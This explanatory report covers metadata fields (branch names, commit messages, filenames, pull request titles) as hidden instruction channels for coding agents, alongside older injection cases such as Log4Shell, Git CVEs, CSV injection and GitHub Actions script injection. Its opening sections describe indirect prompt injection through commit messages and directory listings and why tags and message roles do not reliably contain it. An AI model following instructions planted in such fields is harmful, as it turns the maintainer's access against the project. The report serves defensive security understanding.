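# Metadata Fields as Hidden Instruction Channels for Tool-Using Language Model Agents

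## What is a metadata field, and how can it instruct an agent?

A metadata field is a short piece of data that names or describes something, such as a filename, a document's title, an author's name or a label. Conventional software has sorted by these fields, logged them and built commands from them for decades. Agents, which are language models that call tools such as a shell or a file editor to carry out tasks, now read them too. Agents take instructions in ordinary language, and many metadata fields can hold ordinary language, so anyone able to write one can try to tell an agent what to do. Security researchers class this as prompt injection, an attack in which a language model follows instructions in text that was supplied as data. Many of the published cases involve coding agents, which routinely read names and descriptions written by strangers.

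### What comes with a pull request

An outside contributor might want to make a small fix to an open-source project. The project's repository, which the code-hosting platform GitHub likens to a project's folder, holds all the files and the revision history of each. The contributor makes a personal copy of the repository (a fork) and works there on a branch, which is a named parallel version. Each saved change is a commit, and a commit message briefly describes it. When the fix is ready, the contributor opens a pull request, a proposal that the people who run the project accept or reject.

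The maintainer, who looks after the repository, wants help with the review. On GitHub's website, the maintainer can request a review from Copilot, the platform's coding agent, with a click. The maintainer can also use a workflow, an automated job that the platform runs when an event occurs. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* explains that a comment mentioning Claude, the AI company's agent, can start Claude inside such a workflow.

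The maintainer probably thinks of this as handing over some code. The agent gets more than that. GitHub's *Application card* for the Copilot agents describes the review feature as covering "pull request diffs and metadata" (a diff is the record of what changed), and gives the title and body as examples of what goes to the model alongside the code. An agent that can run commands can fetch a good deal more. GitHub's *gh pr view*, the manual page for a command that displays a pull request, lists 46 fields that the command can return. The ones that matter most here are those in which somebody chooses the words:

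| Field | Harmless example | Who chooses the text |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Fix login timeout | The person who opens the pull request |
| Branch name | fix-login-timeout | The contributor, in their own fork |
| Commit message | Raise session limit to 30 minutes | Whoever made the commit |
| Commit author | A name and an email address | Whoever made the commit, in their own Git settings |
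| Account name | A username | The account holder, within the platform's rules |
| File and directory names | login/session.py | The contributor, for anything the change adds or renames |
| Labels | bug | Usually someone on the project |

A stranger can write every row except the labels. The commit author is easy to mistake for a verified identity. Git, the program that tracks the changes, takes it from a setting on the contributor's own computer. SciNet, a computing centre at the University of Toronto, describes the command for this as one that sets "user details like name and email". The account name is a separate field, which the platform ties to a login.

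Projects review contributions before accepting them to keep out bad ones, but an agent that conducts the review has to read a contribution before it can be rejected. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request in which all the code changes are benign and one commit message contains instructions. The message enters the agent's input whether or not the maintainer later approves the change, and it can influence the review itself.

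### How a field reaches the model

A language model on its own only receives and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gathers its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a directory. After carrying out a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

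A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. The context grows with every pass through the loop, and the user never typed or saw much of the added text. A directory listing, for instance, consists almost entirely of names that somebody else chose. In *Takedown*, a security analysis of eight coding agents, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) count directory listings among the ways an attacker's text can get in. A field can also enter the context without a tool call. Any file, command output or setting from which a harness takes text is a context source, and Li and colleagues found harnesses that automatically collect directory trees, branch names or recent commit messages, mostly without documenting it.

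The harness gives each piece of context a message role, which indicates how much authority the model should give it. For OpenAI's models, Li and colleagues list five roles, from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Other vendors use similar rankings with slightly different names. OpenAI instructs its models to prioritize the higher-authority instruction when two conflict. This helps, but a role only influences how much weight the model gives the text, and its effect depends on how well the model has learned to respect it and on whether the harness chose the right one. If a harness files a stranger's commit message under "system", the model has been told to treat the message as more trustworthy than it is.

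### One branch name, two readers

Metadata fields caused security problems long before agents existed, through command injection, an attack in which a shell or another conventional interpreter executes data as code. Prompt injection resembles command injection but works by a different mechanism. The harmless branch name from the table, fix-login-timeout, illustrates the difference.

Suppose a workflow includes a short shell script that prints the name of the branch. The script contains a placeholder for the name, and the platform replaces it with the actual name before the shell starts, a step called interpolation. The shell then receives one finished line of text and parses it by a fixed grammar. Spaces separate words, and certain punctuation marks end one command and begin another, or tell the shell to replace an expression with its result. Letters and hyphens inside a word have no such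 effect, so a name made only of those is printed as it is. If the name contained any of that punctuation, the shell could run part of it as a command, because nothing in the line shows which characters came from the script's author and which from a stranger. This flaw still occurs in agent workflows. In 2025 GitHub Security Lab reported it in PraisonAI, a project whose workflow component for running Claude Code pasted the titles and bodies of issues straight into a script.

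Suppose that a harness gets the current branch name from Git and adds it to the context, perhaps after the words "Current branch". The name becomes part of the same sequence as the maintainer's request, the code and everything else. No grammar marks any part of that sequence as a command. The model treats text as an instruction if its training has disposed it to act on that text, which varies with the wording, position, role and task. This branch name is probably useful, because the model infers that the change concerns login timeouts and checks the code against that purpose. If the name instead read as a direction to the reviewer, and the model complied, that would be prompt injection.

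Even the harmless name is phrased as a command. Git users also conventionally write commit messages as commands ("Fix login timeout", "Remove old tests"), which experienced developers read as descriptions of what a change does. A model has to make the same inference from context each time. A filter that removed everything phrased as a command would therefore remove a large share of legitimate metadata.

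Defenses that work for a shell may not work for a model. A shell's grammar is public and the same on every run, so a programmer can look up which characters are dangerous, or pass the branch name in a way that keeps the shell from parsing it. No such list exists for a model, which may ignore a sentence on one run and follow it on the next. A rule that allows only letters, digits and hyphens makes a branch name harmless in the script above, but the name can still contain an English sentence. Many harnesses put tags around each piece of context to show where it came from, but these tags cannot guarantee where untrusted text ends because, as Li and colleagues point out, they are plain text to the model, with no special standing.

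### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In the earliest prompt injections, now called direct prompt injections, the attacker was the user, who typed to a chatbot to override its instructions or extract them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone other than the user writes the prompt. The attacker places instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve, and the application delivers them to the model while serving someone else. The paper demonstrates such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and the researchers' own test applications. It argues that when a model retrieves text, processing untrusted data is analogous to executing arbitrary code.

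A hostile metadata field is a case of indirect injection. An outsider writes it, the maintainer's agent reads it, and the agent then acts with the access that the maintainer or the workflow gave it. Greshake and colleagues also distinguish passive delivery, where the text sits in a public place until something retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, for example by email. A pull request can deliver text both ways. The attacker submits it unasked, and its arrival may start a workflow. If the project accepts it, its filenames and commit messages stay in the repository, where later agents can read them.

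Usage of "direct" and "indirect" injection varies slightly. Lee and colleagues count names in a directory listing as indirect injection, but they count a project's rule files, which hold standing instructions for the agent, as direct injection even when an attacker wrote them. They do this because the harness inserts rule files into the prompt as instructions, and seven of the eight agents did so without notifying the user. Metadata doesn't fit this scheme well. When a harness copies commit messages into a high-authority role, a stranger's text arrives indirectly but is still placed among the instructions. The more common usage depends on who delivers the text, so it would still classify this case as indirect.

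### Three senses of "hidden"

Reports of prompt injection often call the injected text hidden. The word covers three situations, and they call for different remedies.

Some characters do not display. The most familiar is the line ending, and Unicode includes many others, some with legitimate uses in particular scripts. A person looking at a field that contains these characters sees a gap or nothing, but software can detect them reliably because each has a known code.

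In other cases the characters are ordinary, but the interface leaves them out. A web page may shorten a long title, show only the first line of a commit message, or omit a comment marked as not for display. TechRepublic's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* describes an attack in which GitHub's normal interface did not show part of a pull request's description, but Copilot Chat still read it. The remedy is to show people the full text or to remove the undisplayed part before the model receives it. GitHub removes it for the Copilot agent that works on assigned tasks and calls this filtering "hidden characters", although its example is an HTML comment, which is ordinary text that browsers do not render.

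Other text is in plain view, but nobody checks it, such as a filename six directories down or the message on the fourth of nine commits. Reviewers skip these fields because they are there to look at code and the fields are nearly always dull. Metadata fields usually fall into this category. It is the hardest of the three to fix because the only thing wrong with the text is its meaning, which filters for invisible characters or undisplayed comments won't catch.

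A model receives the text its harness supplies rather than the rendered page, so a filename that a person would skim past can reach it along with the maintainer's request. Greshake and colleagues saw this in Bing Chat's sidebar, where instructions on a web page affected the model even though the user could not see them. The model can also receive less than a person can see. One harness that Li and colleagues examined fetches a one-line summary of each of the five latest Git commits, so the model starts without the longer text that a person could open and read. A reviewer therefore can't reliably tell from the screen what text the agent has received.

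## How did names and log entries carry attacks before language models?

In most of the well-documented attacks that predate agents, one program passed on a name as plain data, and another program then parsed it by its own rules.

### Filenames that look like options

A filename on a Unix-like system such as Linux can traditionally be almost any sequence of bytes, but it cannot contain a slash, which separates directories, or the null byte, which marks the end of the name. Spaces, line endings and leading hyphens are allowed. *Fixing Unix/Linux/POSIX Filenames* (Wheeler, 2009) describes the problems this causes.

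The simplest example involves cat, a command that prints the contents of files. Unix commands take options as words that begin with a hyphen, and a common version of cat has an option, -n, that numbers the lines. Suppose a directory contains a file named "-n", and somebody asks the shell to run cat on every file there. The shell expands the request into a list of filenames and passes it to cat. Options arrive in the same list, and only the hyphen distinguishes them from filenames, so cat treats "-n" as an option and numbers the lines. Wheeler gets the same result from a Python script that never invokes a shell. Numbering lines is harmless, but other commands have options that delete files or start other programs.

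Anyone who can get a file onto the machine, for instance inside an archive or a repository, can give it a name that begins with a hyphen. The programmer has wrongly assumed that the command will treat every such name as a filename rather than an option. Wheeler recommends putting "./", which means "in this directory", before each name, so that none begins with a hyphen. A better-known remedy is a double hyphen that marks the end of the options, but some commands don't support it.

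Spaces and line endings cause a different error. Scripts often pass filenames between tools as a list, and many tools split such lists at spaces, so they read a file named "a b" as two files, "a" and "b". Splitting only at line endings also fails, because filenames can contain those too. A flaw of this kind in uscan, a Debian packaging tool, let remote attackers delete arbitrary files by putting a whitespace character in a filename. The null byte is a reliable separator because no filename can contain it. The 2024 edition of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, made null-separated lists official for a few tools, but not for other common ones such as grep and sort.

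These remedies work only if every programmer remembers them. Wheeler has recommended the "./" habit for many years and concludes that "the teaching is not working". In *Filenames and Pathnames in Shell*, Wheeler (2010) writes that some programming books teach the wrong method and that even the POSIX standard sometimes gets it wrong. The operating system could instead refuse troublesome names, but the POSIX committee chose to keep allowing them. In a post on the oss-sec mailing list (2025), Wheeler described a draft Linux add-on that would by default reject names with control characters (invisible characters such as tabs and line endings), leading hyphens or trailing spaces.

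### A branch name in the shell prompt

Git comes with an optional script that shows the current branch in the shell's prompt, the short text before each command a user types. In one of its two documented setups, the script copied the branch name into the variable that holds the prompt. Bash and zsh expand that variable whenever they draw the prompt, which includes running any command embedded in it. A stranger who published a repository with a command in its branch name could therefore run code on the computer of a developer who cloned it and opened a shell in its directory, even if the developer ran nothing from the repository.

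The script treated the branch name as display text, although the shell would parse it again. Hansen's *git-prompt.sh* patch (2014) fixed this without restricting branch names. The patched script stores the name in a separate variable, and the prompt contains only a reference to that variable. The shell replaces the reference with the name and does not expand the result further.

The fix reached users slowly. Hansen wrote the patch in April 2014, and Git 1.9.3 included it. The flaw got its number in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2014-9938, much later, and Bonaccorso (2017) announced it in *git* in March 2017. A Red Hat bug report, *CVE-2014-9938 git* (Mariš, 2017), traces the vulnerable setup to Git 1.8.1. It also lists a corrected package for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 in August 2017, more than three years after the patch.

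### A path that changed after Git checked it

A repository can include other repositories as submodules. Whoever publishes the outer repository writes the file that lists the submodules' addresses and the paths where they belong. The leading-hyphen problem appeared here in 2018, when GitHub (2018) reported that Git's clone command could treat a submodule's address as one of its own options. The Git project responded with stricter checks on those values.

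A later flaw in Git, CVE-2025-48384, involves the carriage return, an invisible character that some systems use as part of a line ending. David Leadbeater, who found the flaw during an audit, explains its cause in *CVE-2025-48384* (2025). Git reads a submodule's path, checks it, and writes it to a second settings file. The code that writes settings put quotation marks around values that contained certain characters, but the carriage return was not one of them. The code that reads settings drops an unquoted carriage return at the end of a line. A path ending in a carriage return could therefore pass the check and then lose that character when Git read it back.

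Git then put the submodule's files in a location that it had never checked. *Multiple vulnerabilities fixed in Git* (Blau, 2025) explains that an attacker could make this location a directory of hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, and so get code to run during cloning. The Git project released a fix on July 8, 2025, that makes Git add quotation marks when it finds a carriage return. On August 25, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities. For people who could not upgrade immediately, GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* advised against automatically fetching submodules from untrusted repositories. GitHub Desktop, the company's graphical client, fetched submodules automatically by default.

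Windows was not directly vulnerable because it does not allow control characters in filenames. This is good evidence for Wheeler's proposal, because the same rule on Linux and macOS would have blocked the attack there too. The rule would not have stopped a very similar Git flaw from 2024, which Leadbeater notes depended on case-insensitive filesystems.

### Log entries that Log4j interpreted

Web applications commonly log details of the requests they receive, such as the username typed at login, so anyone who can send a request can choose some of the logged text. Many Java applications write their logs with a library called Log4j, which until late 2021 also evaluated certain expressions in the text it logged.

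If a message contained certain placeholders, Log4j replaced them with other text when it made the log entry. JFrog's *Log4Shell 0-day vulnerability* gives a harmless example, a placeholder that becomes the version of Java in use. The feature was on by default, and it applied to text from strangers as well as text from the application's developers. Developers who logged a username had assumed that logging only records text. One type of placeholder used JNDI, a Java interface for looking things up by name, which could contact a remote server and load code from it. According to Apache, the foundation behind Log4j, an attacker who controlled a log message, or a value inserted into one, could run code on the machine. The flaw is CVE-2021-44228, usually called Log4Shell.

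The repair took several releases. Version 2.15.0 turned off placeholders in messages by default, but they still worked in request data that some applications' custom log layouts pulled in by another route. SolarWinds' *JNDI Lookup Functionality Associated with Log4j Vulnerability* gives a login ID as an example of such data. Tenable's *CVE-2021-44228* records that version 2.16.0 removed the message feature completely. Apache now lists 2.17.0 as the fixed version for the follow-up flaw on Java 8 and later. Because the first fix had left another route open, the developers ended up removing capability from the logger rather than cleaning its input.

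### Names that spreadsheets read as formulas

Many websites let staff export records as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the values. The format cannot mark a value as text rather than a formula. When someone opens the file in Excel or LibreOffice Calc, the program treats any cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula. According to *CSV Injection*, published by the web security nonprofit OWASP, a hostile formula can send the spreadsheet's contents elsewhere. It can also take over the computer, either through a flaw in the spreadsheet program or because users tend to dismiss warnings about a file from their own website.

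People's names are a common entry point for these attacks. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a database page on this type of flaw, includes a September 2026 case from wger, an application with gym management features. Any member could put a formula in their first or last name, and it took effect when an administrator opened the exported list. The help-desk program osTicket had the same weakness in user names and ticket summaries. GCVE links 440 recorded vulnerabilities to this type of flaw.

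MITRE, which maintains the standard list of software weaknesses, places the fault with the program that writes the file, for failing to neutralize values that a spreadsheet could interpret, so that program's developers have to anticipate the spreadsheet's syntax. A common fix is to put an apostrophe before a risky value so that the spreadsheet shows it as text. This can go wrong because, as Y-Security's *Testing for CSV Injection* (2026) explains, plus, minus and at signs can also start a formula, and a stray separator or quotation mark can move one of them to the beginning of a new cell. Minus signs also begin negative numbers, and plus signs begin international phone numbers, so a blanket rule alters ordinary data. Y-Security also advises testers to check that the protection survives when someone saves the file in Excel and reopens it.

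### When the screen shows something else

A person who looked closely could have noticed something odd in most of the values above, but not in values that use text-direction characters. English is written left to right, and Arabic and Hebrew right to left, so Unicode includes invisible characters that set the display direction where scripts mix. These characters change the order in which letters appear on screen but not the order in which they are stored.

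Attackers first used control characters that reorder displayed text in filenames. The sender of an email could name an attached program so that it appeared to have a harmless document's extension. The recipient opened it because of the displayed name, but the operating system used the stored name. Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source* (2021), used the same method in source code. A reviewer reads code in display order, but a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reads it in stored order. Most programming languages reject these control characters in the code itself but accept them inside comments and quoted text. There, they can still change how nearby code is displayed, so that part of a comment looks like working code or the reverse. Boucher and Anderson built examples in 12 languages. In each, the displayed code appeared to print nothing, but the program printed a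 line of text.

Boucher and Anderson began telling suppliers on July 25, 2021, and agreed to delay publication for 99 days. All 19 suppliers confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Several reports were quickly dismissed, which they attribute to a habit of closing reports that don't resemble a familiar type of vulnerability. Of the 11 suppliers that offered payments for reported flaws, five paid. A later analysis of the process, announced in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), identified a potential conflict of incentives between commercially sponsored payment programs and the platforms that coordinate fixes across many vendors.

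Suppliers also disagreed about who should fix the problem. Rust's developers made their compiler reject the characters, GCC's developers added a warning, and the Java team thought code editors should handle it. Boucher and Anderson favor a fix in compilers because it would protect everyone downstream. They propose rejecting only direction changes left open at the end of a comment or quoted text, because speakers of right-to-left languages need the characters.

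GitHub helped Boucher and Anderson test how common the pattern was by searching over a billion public commits from 2021. The search matched 7,444 commits, fewer than one in 100,000, and 98.8% of the matches were false positives, such as malformed text in right-to-left languages. The remaining matches included deliberately obscured JavaScript and tools for disguising file extensions. A warning based on this search would seldom appear, but it would nearly always be a false alarm. None of the examples that Boucher and Anderson describe is a confirmed attack on a real project.

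Platforms mostly chose to warn people. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced a banner on files that contain text-direction characters, and Atlassian highlights these characters in products including Bitbucket and Jira. In May 2025, GitHub extended its warning to hidden Unicode text in general and observed that AI in particular may interpret such a file differently from how it appears (GitHub, 2025). Both GitHub announcements concern the contents of files and do not mention filenames, branch names or commit messages.

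A warning about hidden characters also does not catch visible letters that look like other letters. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, demonstrated this in May 2025. The heise online article *New attack scam on GitHub and Co* reports that replacing one letter of a web address with a near-identical one from another part of Unicode changes where the address leads, and that neither reviewers nor automated checks easily notice. In an update to *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), Stenberg wrote that GitHub had said it was working on a fix.

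### Text that is inert in one program and active in the next

| Field | Who could write it | What interpreted it | Assumption that failed | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filename | Anyone who supplied a file | A Unix command | A list of names holds only names | Scripts add "./" or separate names with null bytes |
| Branch name (CVE-2014-9938) | The repository's publisher | The shell, drawing its prompt | A prompt only displays the name | The prompt refers to a variable |
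| Submodule path (CVE-2025-48384) | The repository's publisher | Git's settings reader | A checked path stays the same | Git quotes carriage returns |
| Logged value (CVE-2021-44228) | Anyone who sent a request | Log4j | Logging only records text | Log4j stopped interpreting messages |
| Name in an exported table | Any user of the site | A spreadsheet program | Exported text stays text | The exporter neutralizes formula characters |
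| Filename or code with text-direction characters | The sender or contributor | An operating system or compiler | The screen shows what the machine reads | Platforms show warnings; some compilers reject the text |

The first five fields were harmless in the program that collected them. They became dangerous in a later component with its own syntax, often written by a different team. A gym application's developers don't control Excel, and the developers who logged usernames had not written Log4j. Even within Git, the code that wrote settings and the code that read them handled one character differently. Leadbeater argues that a safer programming language would not have prevented that bug, because it is a logic error in how components communicate. He also doubts the old internet maxim that programs should be liberal in what they accept, because lenient parsing leads components to interpret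 the same text differently.

Such disagreements are hard to prevent by banning specific characters. LWN's *Credential-leaking vulnerability in some Git credential managers* describes a case where Git blocked the usual line-ending character in a repository's address, but some password-storing helper programs also treated a carriage return as a line ending, so a malicious address could make Git send a user's password to the wrong server.

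GitPython, a library for controlling Git from Python programs, had the same problem with commit authors. OSV's *GHSA-v87r-6q3f-2j67* covers applications that used the library to save an author's name or email address in Git's settings. Whoever supplied that value could include a line ending, add a setting and redirect Git to hooks of their choosing. GitPython's developers blocked line endings in version 3.1.50, but they had to release another fix in 3.1.53 because other punctuation in Git's settings format can start a new section without a line ending, according to GitLab's advisory database.

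## How did branch names and titles become code in build pipelines?

Build pipelines, the automated jobs that test, package and publish software, created another place where a harmless name could turn into code. GitHub calls these jobs workflows and runs them through a service called GitHub Actions. Many workflows print, check or reuse a pull request's title or branch name, so the people who write them have to put a stranger's text into a script.

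### A title with an apostrophe

Suppose a project wants a workflow to print the title of each new pull request. The author writes a one-line shell script containing a placeholder, which GitHub calls an expression:

```
run: echo 'Title is ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}'
```

A contributor then opens a pull request called "Don't log out idle users". GitHub starts the job on a machine called a runner. As GitHub's *Script injections* explains, the runner interpolates the title before the shell starts, so the shell receives a temporary script with this line in it:

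```
echo 'Title is Don't log out idle users'
```

The script's author meant the first apostrophe to open a quotation and the last one to close it. But the shell ends the quotation at the apostrophe in the contributor's "Don't", parses the next few words as unquoted text, and treats the last apostrophe as the start of a new quotation. That quotation never closes, so the script fails with a syntax error.

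Text that can end a quotation by accident can also do so on purpose and then add a command. The usual remedy is to keep the expression out of the script:

```
env:
  TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
run: echo "Title is $TITLE"
```

The "env" part sets an environment variable, a named value that a program receives separately from its code. The shell now parses a line that contains only the variable's name, TITLE, and looks up the value afterwards. It does not search that value for closing quotation marks or commands, so it prints the apostrophe as ordinary text. Hansen's fix for the Git prompt relied on the same property of shells, which has no exact equivalent in a language model.

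The script still needs the double quotes around the variable. Without them, the shell splits the title at spaces and treats characters such as the asterisk as filename patterns. Even with the quotes, a title that begins with a hyphen can act as an option if the script passes it to another command. GitHub (2023) warns that the variable still contains untrusted text, and that the same substitution happens in workflow scripts written in JavaScript.

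### The fields on GitHub's list

*Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2* (Lobacevski, 2021) publicised the problem and recommended the environment variable. Lobacevski worked at GitHub Security Lab, where a colleague had built a deliberately vulnerable action (a reusable component that workflows can include) for a hacking contest. Lobacevski then began finding real actions with similar flaws.

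One action, from Atlassian, copied GitHub comments into Jira, the company's issue tracker. The action had its own placeholder syntax, but its documentation mistakenly told users to write GitHub expressions instead. GitHub pasted in the comment, and the action then evaluated any placeholders the commenter had typed. Log4j had a very similar fault, which became public later that year.

GitHub's documentation now tells workflow authors to distrust event fields whose names typically end in one of ten ways:

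| Ending of the field's name | What it usually holds |
|---|---|
| title | The title of an issue or pull request |
| body | A description, comment or review |
| head_ref, ref | A branch name |
| label | The contributor's account name and branch name together |
| message | A commit message |
| name, email | The name and email address of a commit's author |
| default_branch | The name of the main branch in the contributor's fork |
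| page_name | The name of a wiki page |

Branch names and email addresses are the less obvious entries on the list. A branch name cannot contain spaces or colons, but Lobacevski showed that the punctuation it can contain is enough to inject a command. The standards for email addresses are also loose enough to allow command injection. A pull request's number is not on the list because the contributor doesn't choose it.

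The security company Synacktiv argues in *GitHub Actions exploitation* that the list should be longer, because a workflow can also use expressions to paste in environment variables and the outputs of earlier steps. These may contain a stranger's text under a name that the project chose.

### What the trigger puts at risk

GitHub gives each workflow run a token, a temporary credential for the repository. The run may also have access to secrets, such as the password for publishing a package. How much an outsider can gain by injecting a command depends largely on the trigger, the event that starts the workflow.

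GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares two pull request triggers. With pull_request, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed change. A stranger can rewrite that file in a fork, so GitHub gives such runs a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets. Injecting a command gains the stranger very little, because they could have edited the script anyway.

With pull_request_target, the workflow file comes from the project's own default branch, so GitHub gives it secrets and a token that can have write access. Projects use this trigger to label contributions or post comments on them. But the contributor still writes the title, and a script that pastes the title into its code can run the contributor's text with the project's privileges. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before it runs a workflow for a first-time contributor, but RunsOn's *pull_request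 vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions* points out that this does not apply to pull_request_target. New issues and comments also start workflows with the project's privileges, and on most public repositories anyone can post them.

### How common the flaw was

Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues (2023) searched for the flaw across GitHub with ARGUS, a program that uses taint tracking. ARGUS marks as tainted every field that an outsider can write to, then follows its value through the workflow. If the value reaches something that executes text, such as a shell script, ARGUS raises an alert. Values often pass through actions written by other people, so ARGUS first works out which of an action's inputs reach its outputs or commands, then uses this to analyze each workflow that includes the action.

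A workflow in a project called Dynamo shows why this is necessary. It sent the text of an issue to an action that replaced double quotation marks with hyphens, then pasted the result into a script between double quotes. The replacement stopped anyone from closing the quotation, but shells also run commands embedded inside double quotes, so the workflow was still vulnerable. Another project put an issue title in an environment variable but then used an expression to paste its value into the script, which removed the protection.

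ARGUS scanned 2,778,483 workflows, collected in late 2022 from about a million public repositories, and raised alerts on 27,465 workflows (about 1%). The researchers checked 5,643 of these by hand: all 3,643 rated high severity, and random samples of 1,000 each from the medium and low ratings. They confirmed 5,298 as vulnerable, of which 4,307 could let an attacker compromise the repository. They also found 80 vulnerable actions, which expose any workflow that uses them. GitHub confirmed a random sample of the findings.

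About 60% of the alerts were low severity, meaning an attacker could run a command but could not affect the repository. Some of the high ratings depended on a bug that let outsiders open pull requests between a project's existing branches. GitHub has since fixed that bug, which reduces the number of high-severity alerts from 3,643 to 3,244.

Branch names were the most common source of risk. The researchers counted 32,568 workflows that used one of GitHub's two main fields for a contributor's branch name, compared with 6,469 that used a pull request's title. In actions, branch names made up about three-quarters of the tainted sources.

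### A helper for branch names

GitHub supplies branch names in different fields for different events, so many workflow authors used an action called tj-actions/branch-names to get the right one. Muralee and colleagues identified the action as vulnerable in August 2023, and the flaw was listed as CVE-2023-49291 that December. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the action placed the branch name directly in a shell script, so an attacker could use the name to steal secrets or misuse the workflow's token. Version 7.0.7 fixed the flaw.

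The developers had tried to make the name safe by passing it to a command that escapes dangerous characters, as shown in the faulty lines that Ecosyste.ms reproduces from GitHub's advisory. But an expression supplied the name, so the shell parsed it before the escaping command ran. *CVE-2023-49291 and More* (Khan, 2024) describes a separate vulnerability in the project's tests, which the developers fixed the same month.

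The action had another injection flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-54416. This time it escaped the name correctly, but a later line removed the escaping before passing the name on. OSV's *tj-actions/branch-names has a Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw critical and lists version 9.0.0 as the fix. A workflow that pasted the action's output into a script could run a command hidden in the name. Passing the output through an environment variable instead did not rely on the escaping.

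### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python library for computer vision on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, and maintains a GitHub action. An August 2024 advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GitHub Actions Script Injection in ultralytics/actions* (2024), reported that this action pasted branch names into a shell script. The advisory recommended using environment variables instead.

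Less than four months later, an attacker got into the company's pipeline through the same type of flaw. The security company Snyk traces the entry to two pull requests with commands in their branch names. A code-formatting workflow that used pull_request_target pasted those names into a shell command.

The attacker got from the formatting workflow to the one that published the library through the cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later runs don't have to download them again. Tampered files from the cache ended up in the next two releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker then published two more malicious releases with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that the releases delivered cryptocurrency-mining software and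 that the first was available for about 12 hours.

PyPI had signed records of where the first two releases came from. The records were valid because the project's real workflow had built and published those releases. They could not show that the build had used tampered files, but they helped investigators narrow the search to the source code or the build. The last two releases had no such records, which pointed to a stolen token.

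Ultralytics called the attack sophisticated. William Woodruff of the security company Trail of Bits disagreed. In a reply quoted by Gooding, he said the weakness had been publicly documented since at least 2021 and that Ultralytics' action had contained a flaw of "the exact same type" earlier that year.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool with about 6 million weekly installs from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On August 21, 2025, its developers added a workflow that ran on `pull_request_target` and checked the titles of pull requests. One line of a shell script in the workflow used an expression to print the title. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* reproduces the project's advisory, which gives a detailed timeline.

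A warning appeared on X about six hours after the merge. The developers noticed it the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. They understood that a title could run a command but did not see how this could expose secrets, because the title check had none.

Two days later, an attacker opened a pull request with a command in its title. The Nx team believes the pull request targeted an outdated branch that still contained the vulnerable workflow. At that time GitHub ran the targeted branch's copy of the workflow, so the repair to the main branch did not stop the attack. The run's token could not write to the main branch, which had extra protection, but it could start the project's publishing workflow on code the attacker had altered. That workflow had access to a secret, the npm publishing token, which the altered code sent to the attacker.

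On August 26 the attacker used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx, which stayed on npm for about four hours. These versions searched users' computers for credentials and posted them to public GitHub repositories under the victims' own accounts. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem for the project, adds that they tried to use AI tools already installed on those computers, such as Claude and Gemini.

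Strumpflohner attributes the theft to a combination of the title check, a publishing workflow that other programs could start, and a token with write access. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories, and Nx still had the old setting. The Nx developers have since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and a person now has to approve each release.

### Why the flaw persisted

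An expression looks like a variable and behaves like one with most titles, so the faulty script passes its tests and its author has no reason to look up how substitution works. Even well-informed projects made this mistake. Python Security's *Vulnerability in GitHub Actions workflow for PyPI* describes a branch-name injection in the registry's own repository in July 2021, six months after Lobacevski's article. In October 2025, GitHub Security Lab reported that another project's release workflow pasted a branch name between single quotes, much like the example with the apostrophe.

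Even people who knew about the flaw could underestimate it. The Nx developers looked for secrets in the vulnerable workflow and found none. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (Khan, 2026) describes a workflow in Google's Angular project that pasted in a branch name but had a read-only token and used no secrets. It could still have led to a compromise through the shared cache. Muralee and colleagues judged impact by write access and secrets, so some workflows they rated low severity may have been more dangerous.

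Fixing a single vulnerable line is simple, but a project may have others in places where its developers don't look, such as third-party actions and old branches. Synacktiv found that the AutoGPT project had fixed its main branch but left a release branch vulnerable.

Scanners missed many cases too. GitHub's own query found 1,731 of the 5,298 workflows that Muralee and colleagues had confirmed as vulnerable. GitHub later acknowledged that its early queries caught only simple cases because they lacked taint tracking.

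Reporting was also slow. Few of the affected projects had turned on GitHub's private channel for vulnerability reports, so Muralee and colleagues posted public requests in 1,730 repositories asking for a way to report workflow flaws privately. When they published, they had reported flaws in 185 and seen 93 fixed.

All of this left the work to individual projects, and GitHub was slow to change the defaults that made mistakes costly. It has now changed several of them:

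- Since December 2025, pull_request_target has always used the workflow on the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). This closes the route through outdated branches that the attacker used against Nx.
- In June 2026, GitHub stopped most workflows that outsiders can start from writing to the default branch's cache, as GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes. The Ultralytics attacker had relied on that access.
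- The same month, GitHub (2026) made its standard action for fetching code refuse a fork's code in privileged workflows. This prevents a related attack, but it does not affect titles or branch names pasted into a script.
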